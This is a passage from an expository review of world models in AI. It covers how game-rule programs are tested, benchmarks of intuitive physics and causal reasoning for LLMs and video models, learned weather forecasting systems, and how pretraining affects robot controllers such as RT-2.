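where c is the loss in win rate that the missing rule causes, r is the share of random games in which the rule matters and N is the number of random games in the test. With 40 games, the chance that none of them involves the rule is 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%. Multiplied by a loss of 9.1 percentage points, this gives an expected loss of about 3 points. With 200 games, the chance of missing the rule falls below 1%.

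Adding random games is not always a practical way to find a model's faults. Aguilar Martín constructed a game called Beacon in which random players almost never reach the decisive position. A faulty function for inferring the hidden state passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but a player using it then lost every game that mattered. Replacing one of the 2,000 games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault. The remedy is to test a model on the states its planner will visit. Rodionov's first agent did something similar by comparing each step of a plan with the real result.

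PoE-World also provides evidence of a gap between predictive accuracy and planning success. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues added rules that forbid impossible scenes in Montezuma's Revenge, the number of successful plans rose from two to five out of nine, but accuracy in predicting the next observation rose only from 30% to 31%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a model with many errors can still support planning if it avoids the ones that would mislead the planner.

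Finding a fault is easier than repairing it. Aguilar Martín gave 54 real examples of the missing chess rule and 12 rounds of repair to GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, and neither found the rule. When the written instructions included the rule, the LLM coded it correctly on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that the GPT-5 models tested translated the rules they were given into code but did not infer the missing one from examples. It is still a conjecture that this holds for all LLMs.

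The result does not hold in every setting. The ARC-AGI-3 agents received no rules and still solved many games, including eight with GPT-5.4. They could choose their own experiments and had hours to analyse the results, whereas the LLM in the chess study received only failed cases. The incomplete rule book may also have led that LLM to trust the text over the examples. But the result is a warning for anyone who gives an LLM an almost complete description of a system.

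### How far games resemble the physical world

Games give this method several advantages that a laboratory lacks. The most important is that any mismatch between the prediction and the game, even in one cell out of 4,096, shows that the program is wrong. Real measurements contain errors, so a check has to allow some difference, and a program that lacks a term for weak friction can still pass. The probabilities in PoE-World and OneLife offer a way to score imperfect predictions, but neither system has handled data from real sensors.

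The state is also much easier to obtain in these experiments than in the physical world. Khan and colleagues rebuilt their game so that a single structured list contains everything needed to compute the next state, and the state is similarly easy to read in grid worlds such as those in AutumnBench. A camera pointed at a sliding cup does not record the cup's mass or the friction beneath it. Courtis and colleagues say that OPINE-World would need significant changes to handle continuous worlds or chance, and Rodionov leaves open what programs and checks would add in noisier worlds.

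The games are also programs themselves, so a program that reproduces each one perfectly must exist. There is no such guarantee for a falling sheet of paper. A correct rule for moving one square still holds after a thousand moves, whereas a simulation of an unstable physical system drifts away from reality even when its equations are correct.

In one respect, the physical world is easier to model than the games in ARC-AGI-3. The games use newly invented rules so that memory won't help, while the laws of motion are the same everywhere and are in the textbooks that LLMs learn from. An LLM's prior may even supply a rare rule that the data lack. For example, a thousand recorded pushes of a cup in the middle of a table contain no evidence of what happens at the edge. A model fitted only to those pushes would pass every test on them without learning that the cup can fall, which an LLM has already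 learned from text.

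## Benchmarks of intuitive physics and causal reasoning

Many benchmarks directly test whether a model predicts that a cup will fall when someone pushes it off a table. The score alone reveals little about inductive bias, because it depends on several abilities. Suppose a multimodal LLM, which accepts images or video as well as text, is given a picture of a cup tipping over the edge and wrongly predicts that it will stay put. The LLM may lack the relevant knowledge of physics, but it may also have located the edge wrongly, made a reasoning error or misinterpreted the required answer format. A correct answer is also ambiguous, because the question may have been in the training data (contamination).

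Researchers can separate these causes only by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. To compare an LLM with a compact or structured model, they would have to give both the same problems and information. Few benchmarks make this comparison. Without it, even a very low score for LLMs doesn't show that a compact model would do better.

### Exploring an unknown world

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutumnBench, which tests whether an agent can learn how an unfamiliar world works by exploring it. The benchmark has 43 small worlds. Each is a grid of coloured cells, usually 16 × 16, whose objects follow a short program. Some worlds resemble Atari games, while others imitate growing plants or a sandcastle, and 17 of the 43 include randomness.

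An agent first explores a world for as long as it likes. It can press arrow keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world to its starting state, and nothing it does earns points. It then faces one of three tasks, which makes 129 tasks in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a recording in which part of the grid is covered towards the end, and picks the missing piece from six options.
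- In change detection, it plays in a version of the world where one rule changes partway through, and has to name the moment of the change. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
- In planning, it has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resetting.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and gave each of them five tasks, so about 20 people attempted each task. The human score was 90.2%. Five AI models from 2025, given one attempt per task, scored between 15.7% and 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, which the team added later, scored 39.9%. The table gives the percentages by task.

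| Agent | Masked frame | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |
| Random choices | 16.7 | – | 39.9 |

For the human score on each task, the team used the 80th percentile of the 20 participants' scores rather than the average, because online participants vary in how hard they try. Where an answer is either right or wrong, five successes among 20 people are enough for a perfect human score. The gap between a typical participant and the models is therefore smaller than the gap between the reported scores.

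The random agent reached the planning goal more often than any of the five original models. It had up to 1,000 steps, whereas the models could stop at any time, so running for longer may explain part of its lead. Even so, its result means that a planning score of 35% is not evidence of a world model.

People explored differently from the models. Ignoring repeats, resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of people's actions, but together they made up less than 7% of any model's. After a reset, people tended to replay their previous actions with a small variation, as in a controlled experiment. The overlap between action sequences before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models, where 1 means the sequences were identical. People also triggered 92.5% of the rules in the worlds' programs, compared with 69% to 83% for the models. Four of the five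 models scored significantly higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules.

Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one world show how a poorly chosen control can lead to a wrong conclusion. A blue cell moved whenever Claude pressed a key, and Claude concluded that the left key moves it right and the other three keys move it left. To check whether the cell moved automatically, Claude tried a command meant for stepping through recordings and noted no change. It didn't mention the wait action in its notes on this phase. During the test, the cell moved around while nobody pressed anything, so it had probably been moving by itself from the start.

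AutumnBench includes a compact baseline of a kind, an agent that was given each world's true program. This agent still scored below people on all three tasks. Its search for a plan stopped at a depth of 10, and in worlds with random events it had to average over many simulated runs. No agent in the comparison had to learn such a program, as WorldCoder does, so the results don't show whether learning one would work better than an LLM reasoning in text. An obvious candidate is the 2023 work by Ria Das and colleagues on discovering such programs automatically, which also produced Autumn, the language the worlds are written in.

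The format also affected the scores. People watched a moving picture, while the models read tables of colour names. On a subset of 24 tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet scored from 6% to 26% depending on how the team worded the instructions. Better models may also close much of the gap soon, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In July 2026, an agent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reached 100% on the public games using an executable world model.

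### Surprise at impossible events

Infants cannot explain what they expect to happen, but they look longer at events that surprise them. Psychologists use this in violation-of-expectation tests, where they show an infant two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, they presumably expected the ball to keep existing.

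For models that predict video, prediction error replaces looking time as the measure of surprise. The model receives the start of a clip and predicts the rest, and its "surprise" is the difference between the prediction and the actual continuation. It passes if the impossible clip produces more surprise than the possible one, so guessing gives 50%. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind this measure, which is that a model that has captured real physics should produce less surprise on plausible videos. A flickering shadow can also raise the error, so the two clips must match in everything except the physics.

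V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, predicts a learned summary of the missing part of a video rather than its pixels, as LeCun recommends, so it can ignore unpredictable details. It learned from ordinary videos without text, so it is not an LLM. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three collections of possible and impossible clips. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which has simple animated scenes, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Two multimodal LLMs, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a model that predicts pixels hardly did better than untrained networks.

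The untrained networks, which serve as a control, should score 50%, but they averaged 58% on GRASP clips about whether an object has support, so some answers could be inferred from superficial differences. V-JEPA scored 98% on those clips, far more than such differences can explain. It was not significantly better than an untrained network at judging collisions or solidity, perhaps because it processes too few frames per second to follow a brief contact. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) found similar scores for a related model trained with a different method, so the result does not depend on V-JEPA's particular training method.

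*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test, which weakens Garrido and colleagues' conclusion that a network does not need hardwired knowledge of objects to acquire intuitive physics. The test uses photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Its clips come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path that either has a brick on it or is clear. In the two possible clips, the ball changes direction when the brick is there and goes straight on when the path is clear. The two impossible clips swap these motions, so a model cannot pass just by favouring one kind of motion.

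The table gives accuracy in percent on the old and new tests. Bordes and colleagues kept the answers to the held-out clips unpublished to prevent contamination.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (multimodal LLM) | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
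| GPT-4o (multimodal LLM) | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA led Gemini by more than 40 points on the old test, but V-JEPA 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are indistinguishable on the new one, and neither is far above chance. With 344 held-out clips, the standard error of a score from random guessing is about 2.7 points. V-JEPA's knowledge of objects was evidently limited to simple scenes or short periods out of sight.

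Bordes and colleagues measured prediction error in the video models but had to ask the multimodal LLMs in words whether a clip was plausible, so the comparison is not quite fair to either kind of model. On the main set, they tried several prompts and settings and reported each model's best result, which favours models whose results vary a lot from run to run. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

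Neither study ran a structured model, although Garrido and colleagues describe such models as a rival approach. Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind had tested one in a 2022 study. Their network, PLATO, represents each object separately. It showed the right pattern of surprise for five basic concepts after as little as 28 hours of animated video, while similar networks without separate objects did much worse. This is good evidence that structure helps when data are scarce, but PLATO also received the outline of every object, which V-JEPA did not.

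Expecting familiar physics is also a different ability from learning unfamiliar physics. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) tests whether multimodal LLMs can infer new physical rules from examples and reports that they struggle. A strong prior can even make new rules harder to learn. An infant who sees a ball pass through a wall is surprised at first but can then adapt, and a surprise score measures only the initial reaction.

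### Comparing generated videos with real ones

Physics-IQ tests video generators against recordings of real experiments. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* to find out whether these models learn physical principles or only produce realistic-looking images. The benchmark has 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, such as a ball knocking over dominoes. The team performed each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. A generator receives the start of the experiment as a clip or a single frame, usually with a text description, and has to produce the next five seconds.

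The score depends on where, when and how strongly things move in the generated video, and on how closely its pixels match the real ones. Two real takes of the same experiment also differ, so their similarity counts as 100%. If the area of motion in a generated splash overlaps with the real one by 30%, and the two real takes overlap by 60%, the generator gets 50% on that measure.

An audit a year later found that many things besides physics affected the score. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, judged the descriptions of 69 of the 198 test videos to be unclear or wrong. They also found movements unrelated to the experiment in 59 videos. After they rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movements and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally, the six generators they tested scored between 25.3 and 34.8 out of 100. xAI's Grok Imagine Video came first,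 and Wan 2.2, which led under the original rules, fell to third.

The format can affect scores considerably. Better prompts raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because the camera stopped moving around. With the old prompts, its score had fallen from 40.6 in October 2025 to 15.7 in April 2026, presumably because OpenAI had changed the model or the way it ran. Differences of this size are larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six generators.

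Physics-IQ has a physical ceiling but no structured baseline, and it does not test LLMs as predictors. A physics engine could in principle compete, but it would first need the shapes, weights and materials of everything in the scene. The benchmark therefore shows that video generators are far from reproducing real experiments, but not whether a compact model would do better.

### Predicting from the same picture in different ways

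*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) comes much closer to the comparison that other benchmarks lack. It uses pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box extends over the edge of a desk by slightly less than half its length in the first picture and slightly more than half in the second, so only the second box falls. A model must predict both outcomes correctly to solve the pair, so random guessing scores 25% and always giving the same answer scores 0%.

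None of the 11 video generators in the study did better than guessing overall. The best, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of pairs. On simulated scenes, where only the decisive quantity changed, no generator solved more than 5.3%. The generators usually showed the same future for both pictures. Their predictions changed about as often after a harmless shift of the box as after one that made it fall.

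Unlike a model that answers in words, a generator also has to draw the outcome clearly enough for two AI judges to agree on it. To measure the effect of this requirement, Luo and colleagues included the right outcome in the prompt. Gemini Omni Flash then solved 73.7% of pairs. Some of the failures therefore came from difficulty drawing the outcome, but most came from failing to predict it.

The researchers also gave the pictures to Gemini 4 Argon, a leading multimodal LLM, and had it make predictions in three ways. It answered directly, wrote code to measure the picture before answering, or measured the picture and then rebuilt the scene in a physics engine. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The realistic scenes are mostly edited photographs and synthetic stills. The simulated scenes are single pictures, and guessing would get 50% of them right.

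| Method | Realistic pairs | Simulated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, direct answer | 87.3 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring with code | 93.3 | over 99 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring and simulating | over 91 | over 98 |
| Best video generator | 31.3 | – |

The LLM, the prompt and the pictures were the same in the first three rows, so the differences come from how Gemini made its predictions. Its direct answers were mostly right when the box was far from the tipping point, but only 38% were right in the pictures closest to it. Measuring the overhang in pixels nearly eliminated these errors. This suggests that Gemini already had the rule but estimated the state too roughly, a weakness that text-only benchmarks would not reveal.

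The physics engine changed only 4 of 761 predictions and took about ten minutes per picture. Luo and colleagues conclude that the physics is easy once a model has measured the state. This is partly because they chose scenes in which the outcome depends on whether one or a few quantities cross a threshold. The rule for the box fits in one line, but five colliding balls would need a calculation over many steps, so a simulator should matter far more in that case. The test is still strong evidence that an LLM can predict better by applying a compact rule to measured quantities than by answering from the picture without measuring.

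### Seeing, intervening and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes causal questions about what we can expect when we observe something, what will happen if we change it, and what would have happened if it had been different. A barometer illustrates how much the answers can differ. Suppose its needle always follows the air pressure, which is low on 30 days out of 100. It rains on 24 of those days and on 7 of the other 70.

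- If we observe a low needle, the chance of rain is 24/30, or 80%.
- If we turn the needle to "low" by hand every day, it will rain on 31 days out of 100 as before, so the chance is 31%.
- Yesterday the needle was low and it rained. If someone had held the needle at "high", it would still have rained, because the needle has no effect on the weather. The chance is 100%.

Records of the needle and the rain alone give only the first answer. The other two also require a causal model, here one in which pressure both moves the needle and brings the rain. This model is compact, with two arrows and a few probabilities.

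In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues created CLadder to test LLMs on questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. It has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions in English, with the causal relationships and probabilities included. GPT-4 answered 62% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It answered 70% correctly when prompted to identify the causal graph, classify the question and then do the calculation.

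Jin and colleagues also published Corr2Cause, which tests whether an LLM can infer causes from a list of correlations. Suppose A and B are independent of each other but both are correlated with C, and there are no hidden variables. Then A must be a cause of C, because if C caused A, or if A and C were linked through B, A and B would be correlated too. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for random answers. F1 combines the share of a model's causal claims that are right with the share of valid claims it finds. Fine-tuning raised the scores of smaller language models considerably, but the scores fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the text.

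In both benchmarks, a program generated the correct answers from causal graphs. A compact method therefore gets a perfect score if it is given the problem in formal notation, but unlike an LLM, it cannot read the English version. The scores show that LLMs were poor at carrying out causal calculations themselves, but not how well an LLM would do if it translated each problem into a graph and let a program solve it.

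*Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), by Wentao Sun and colleagues, reports that the reasoning model Qwen3-32B had an F1 score of 33 on Corr2Cause with ordinary prompting, and 48 when the prompt had it first write the correlations down as a structured graph. The explicit representation helped where longer reasoning had not solved the problem by itself. But this is one mid-sized model, and stronger ones may differ.

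The best-known explanation of such failures is that LLMs are "causal parrots". Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that LLMs learn from texts that state causal facts, such as the effect of altitude on temperature, and repeat those facts without a causal model. If so, they should do well on familiar relationships and badly on new ones. The poor results on Corr2Cause, whose variables have no familiar meaning, fit this account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the models made mistakes in a long deduction.

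Even if the argument is right, causal facts that an LLM merely repeats can be useful, as they apparently were in the coffee-shop simulation. The argument is a more serious concern for new systems, because no text describes their causal relationships.

On AutumnBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than o3 at predicting masked frames and at planning, but slightly worse at detecting when a rule had changed. To detect a change, an agent has to compare what happens with what would have happened under the old rule. Warrier and colleagues suggest that existing benchmarks don't directly measure this kind of counterfactual reasoning, which may be why models that do well on them improve little at detecting changes.

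It is also uncertain how well a network can apply a causal rule stated in words. *PhysLang* trained five kinds of small network, none of them LLMs, to predict moving blocks from descriptions such as "red blocks are heavy". When two rules contradicted each other, the networks' predictions fell between the two. Shuffling the descriptions raised the error by 50% to 296%. The paper treats this as a sign of fragile correlations, but a network that used the descriptions correctly would also do worse with the wrong ones.

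The answer to a causal question about real objects may depend on something invisible. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes that look almost the same but have different hidden physics. In one, a ball rolls down a ramp into a tower of blocks that may be as light as wood or as heavy as steel. In another, a robot pours a liquid that may be as thin as water or as thick as honey. Multimodal LLMs named the relevant effects but often misjudged outcomes that depended on a threshold, such as whether the tower falls.

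Thorpe and colleagues argue that a robot should build the simplest model that can answer the question it faces. To pour a drink, it needs to know the volume and thickness of the liquid, but not the pattern on the glass. They give worked examples of such models but not a full system that builds them automatically, and they call choosing the model automatically the central open problem. If the weight of the blocks is unknown, a compact model would not help by itself. The robot would have to push one first, or allow for both possibilities.

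## Systems in use: weather forecasting and robots

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, and a robot's grip within seconds. Weather forecasting is also a large test of Sutton's argument for general methods.

The neural networks that now forecast the weather train on records of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. None is an LLM, and those that use transformers share only that design with LLMs. Their results show how weak built-in structure compares with strong built-in structure when data are plentiful, but they are not evidence about training on text. Robots provide some of that evidence, because many robot controllers start out as multimodal LLMs.

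### Three kinds of weather model

A numerical model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each. A supercomputer uses equations for the motion of air and the conservation of mass and energy to calculate how these values change, in steps of a few minutes. The leading example is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its boxes are 9 kilometres wide, so a single thundercloud can fit inside one, and scientists add approximate formulas for the average effects of clouds and turbulence.

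A learned forecaster replaces all of this with a neural network. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2022, receives the two latest states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later. It feeds its predictions back in as input until the forecast reaches ten days. It is a graph network that passes information between points on the globe and contains no equations of motion. DeepMind trained it on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. In DeepMind's tests, it was more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

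Hybrid models keep some of the equations. NeuralGCM calculates the large-scale movement of air from equations and uses a neural network for the processes that numerical models approximate (*Subseasonal Predictability and Atmospheric Dynamics of the 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires*, 2026). Hamiltonian networks similarly fix the known mechanics and learn the rest. NeuralGCM's forecasts are about as good as those of the other two kinds or better, and it needs so little computation that it could be run 1,000 times over two months of weather for the wildfire study.

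A hybrid model can still do worse outside its training data, even though it includes physical equations. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) tested NeuralGCM on storms outside the tropics and found that it did worse when the test excluded its training years. The study attributes the drop to the learned part of the model. NeuralGCM also made these storms too large by the third day.

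### Accuracy and cost in daily use

ECMWF began using its own learned forecaster, AIFS, on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). In July it added an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) reports that this ensemble is up to 20% better than physics-based models on many measures, runs more than ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

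However, its boxes are 31 kilometres wide, while those of the physics-based ensemble are 9. The larger boxes mean that the model needs about a twelfth as many to cover the globe and can take time steps about 3.4 times as long. The difference in resolution could therefore account for a factor of about 40 in computation, which still leaves a large saving that resolution doesn't explain. ECMWF continues to run both systems and regards the physics-based one as indispensable for fine detail.

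The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with a learned model, AIGFS. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, describe it as an emulator of the agency's numerical model, GFS. TechSpot reports that AIGFS needs 0.3% of the computing GFS uses for a 16-day forecast, and that NOAA's energy figures leave out training. NOAA also combines a learned ensemble with its physics-based one. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the combined ensemble consistently beat both in initial tests. This suggests that the two kinds of model make partly different errors, although the combined ensemble's larger size is also an advantage.

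Learned forecasters have done especially well with hurricanes. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. One storm is weak evidence, but *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September the same model had the year's most accurate track forecasts in the Atlantic and eastern and central Pacific, ahead of even the official US forecasts.

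### What the learned forecasters take from physics

Learned forecasters contain few physical laws, but they depend on a model that has them, because it helped produce their training data, ERA5. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining observations with a numerical model, which filled in the large parts of the atmosphere that nobody had measured. The training data therefore already follow the model's equations closely.

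Most learned forecasts also start from a physics-based estimate of the atmosphere's present state. ECMWF makes this estimate by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short numerical forecast. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the temperature errors of the first AIFS rose by up to 20% when ECMWF changed the method in 2026. The atmosphere was the same, but the new estimates differed from those the network was trained on. Fine-tuning on the new estimates removed nearly all of the added error, and ECMWF introduced the updated AIFS in May.

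The same update shows that a model can forecast accurately without reproducing the atmosphere's circulation correctly. In the Hadley circulation, air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. The first AIFS made the vertical winds in this circulation too strong at the top of the atmosphere. The new version reproduces the circulation properly, but Clare and colleagues found that this did not directly improve its accuracy scores. Similarly, in the orbit experiments, the network that resembled Kepler's description predicted better than the one that resembled Newton's. ECMWF has also built a little more structure into the ensemble, including a rule that rainfall cannot be negative.

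ECMWF is testing AI-DOP, a network that predicts future observations directly from past ones, without a physics-based starting point (*From observations to forecasts*, ECMWF, 2026). It is the closest thing to a weather model with no built-in physics at any stage, but it is still a demonstration.

### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather is a natural out-of-distribution test for a neural network, because its training data contain no such value for that place, while the equations of motion still apply. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, with GraphCast and two transformers, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. It identifies 162,751 cases in 2020 in which the temperature at a grid point broke the heat record for that month, along with many cold and wind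 records.

The learned models were mostly better over the whole year, but HRES was better at forecasting all three kinds of record-breaking event at nearly every forecast range. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

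Part of this pattern would appear even with an ideal forecast. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the record is 39. A network that minimises squared error should predict the mean, which is 39. This forecast is 1 degree too low if the temperature reaches 40 and 3 degrees too low if it reaches 42. The error on record days grows with the margin above the record, although no other single number has a lower expected squared error. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes predicts 42. Even a forecast of 42 every day would do well on record days, despite large errors on all other days.

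Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also examining cases in which the forecast, rather than the weather, exceeded the record. HRES still did better. But they judged HRES against its own estimate of the weather and most of the networks against ERA5. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison using the same reference for every model. For heat and cold records, all three networks beat HRES when judged against ERA5, but HRES beat them when judged against ECMWF's operational estimate. HRES had smaller errors with both references only for the strength of record winds.

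Ensembles make a fairer test because they give a probability for each outcome. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They scored forecasts of record heat with the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the predicted probability of a record and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% therefore costs 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it stands, so the score counts both missed records and false alarms.

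The table gives the percentage improvement over the IFS ensemble three days ahead. The last column gives the percentage of heat records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, at ranges from half a day to five days. The corrected IFS adjusts the ensemble's mean and spread using a simple formula with six fitted constants for each place and forecast range.

| Ensemble | All temperatures | Heat records (Brier) | Records above every forecast |
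|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | – | 39–45 |
| IFS, corrected | 14 | 14 | 9–16 |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 17 | 21 | 11–21 |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 25 | 24 | 9–17 |

The learned ensembles predicted records better than the physics-based ensemble, even after the latter was corrected. But the correction, which used only six constants, closed more than half of the gap to WeatherNext 2 in both scores and all of the gap in missed records. Much of the physics-based ensemble's weakness was therefore a systematic error that a compact formula could correct. At 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles also beat the uncorrected IFS, but about half of the records were still hotter than any temperature they had predicted.

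Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles even further beyond the records and found that their advantage for heat grew. But for WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record was set. It gave fewer false alarms but did no better on the records that occurred. On the most extreme cold records, however, its error was about half that of the IFS ensemble. Results for wind were mixed.

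Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which finds that the ranking depends heavily on the choice of score. HRES tends to do better when only observed extremes count, while the networks generally do better when the score also penalises false alarms. The claim that learned forecasters cannot predict beyond local records is therefore too strong, at least for temperature.

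### Learning from other places

Weather that breaks a local record may be ordinary somewhere else. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain to the Dubai area in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area used by two neural networks, GraphCast and AIFS, was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that both networks predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. ECMWF's numerical model also forecast the storm well.

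The training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that brought as much rain. Sun and colleagues conclude that the networks applied what they had learned from those storms to Dubai, and they call this translocation. They found no sign that the networks had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. GraphCast's design probably helps, because it applies the same learned functions everywhere on the globe, much as a graph network applies one force function to every pair of planets.

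An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers separates the two explanations more cleanly because it changed the training data. They retrained another forecaster, FourCastNet, without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, and it could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, it could still forecast category 5 storms in that basin. The network could apply what it had learned about strong storms in other basins, but it could not forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. Equations of motion don't depend on past storms in this way, so this is the best evidence in weather forecasting for strong built-in structure.

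### From a multimodal LLM to a robot controller

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot controller that developers usually make by fine-tuning a multimodal LLM, which roboticists call a vision-language model. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, write such a controller as

π(a | h, c),

the probability of each action a given the history h of observations and actions and a context c, such as an instruction. A world model predicts the next state instead. A VLA can therefore act well without ever predicting what its actions will do, and its success is only indirect evidence that it knows physics.

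Google DeepMind's RT-2, introduced in 2023, shows how the conversion works. Its developers divided each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper moves forward or turns, into 256 steps and gave each step a token. They then fine-tuned the model on recordings of people steering robots. Given a camera picture and an instruction to put an apple in a bowl, the model outputs eight tokens that specify a small movement. The robot carries it out, takes a new picture and repeats the process. Many later VLAs add a separate network that outputs a series of movements as ordinary numbers, which avoids the rounding.

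A VLA still has to deal with properties a camera cannot see, such as weight and friction. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it.

### What language pretraining adds

The RT-2 tests are among the few that partly isolate the effect of pretraining. They compared RT-2 with RT-1, a much smaller controller that trained on the same robot recordings but did not start from a multimodal LLM. On familiar tasks, both succeeded in just over 90% of attempts. With new objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of attempts and RT-1 in 32%. On instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot recordings, such as moving a can to the picture of a particular celebrity, the best version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of attempts and RT-1 in 17%.

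RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, so its developers trained further versions that differed in starting weights, size and whether they continued to be trained on web data. The table gives success rates, in percent, with new objects, backgrounds and rooms.

| Training | 5 billion weights | 55 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, robot data only | 9 | – |
| Pretrained, then robot data only | 42 | 52 |
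| Pretrained, then robot and web data together | 44 | 63 |

Pretraining raised the success rate from 9% to 42% with the design and size unchanged. This probably exaggerates its value, because a network with 5 billion weights is too large to learn from robot recordings alone. The much smaller RT-1 reached 32% without pretraining, so a fairer estimate of the benefit may be the difference between RT-1 and the pretrained RT-2, which is 10 percentage points for the version with 5 billion weights and 30 for the largest. The pretraining combined pictures with text, so the result does not isolate the contribution of text.

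Pretraining on web data mainly helped RT-2 recognise things and understand instructions. The developers varied the objects and surroundings but did not separately vary weight or friction, and they acknowledged that the web data had not taught the robot any new movements. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a pretrained model helps a robot decide which object to move and where, but they hardly test whether the model helps with new dynamics.

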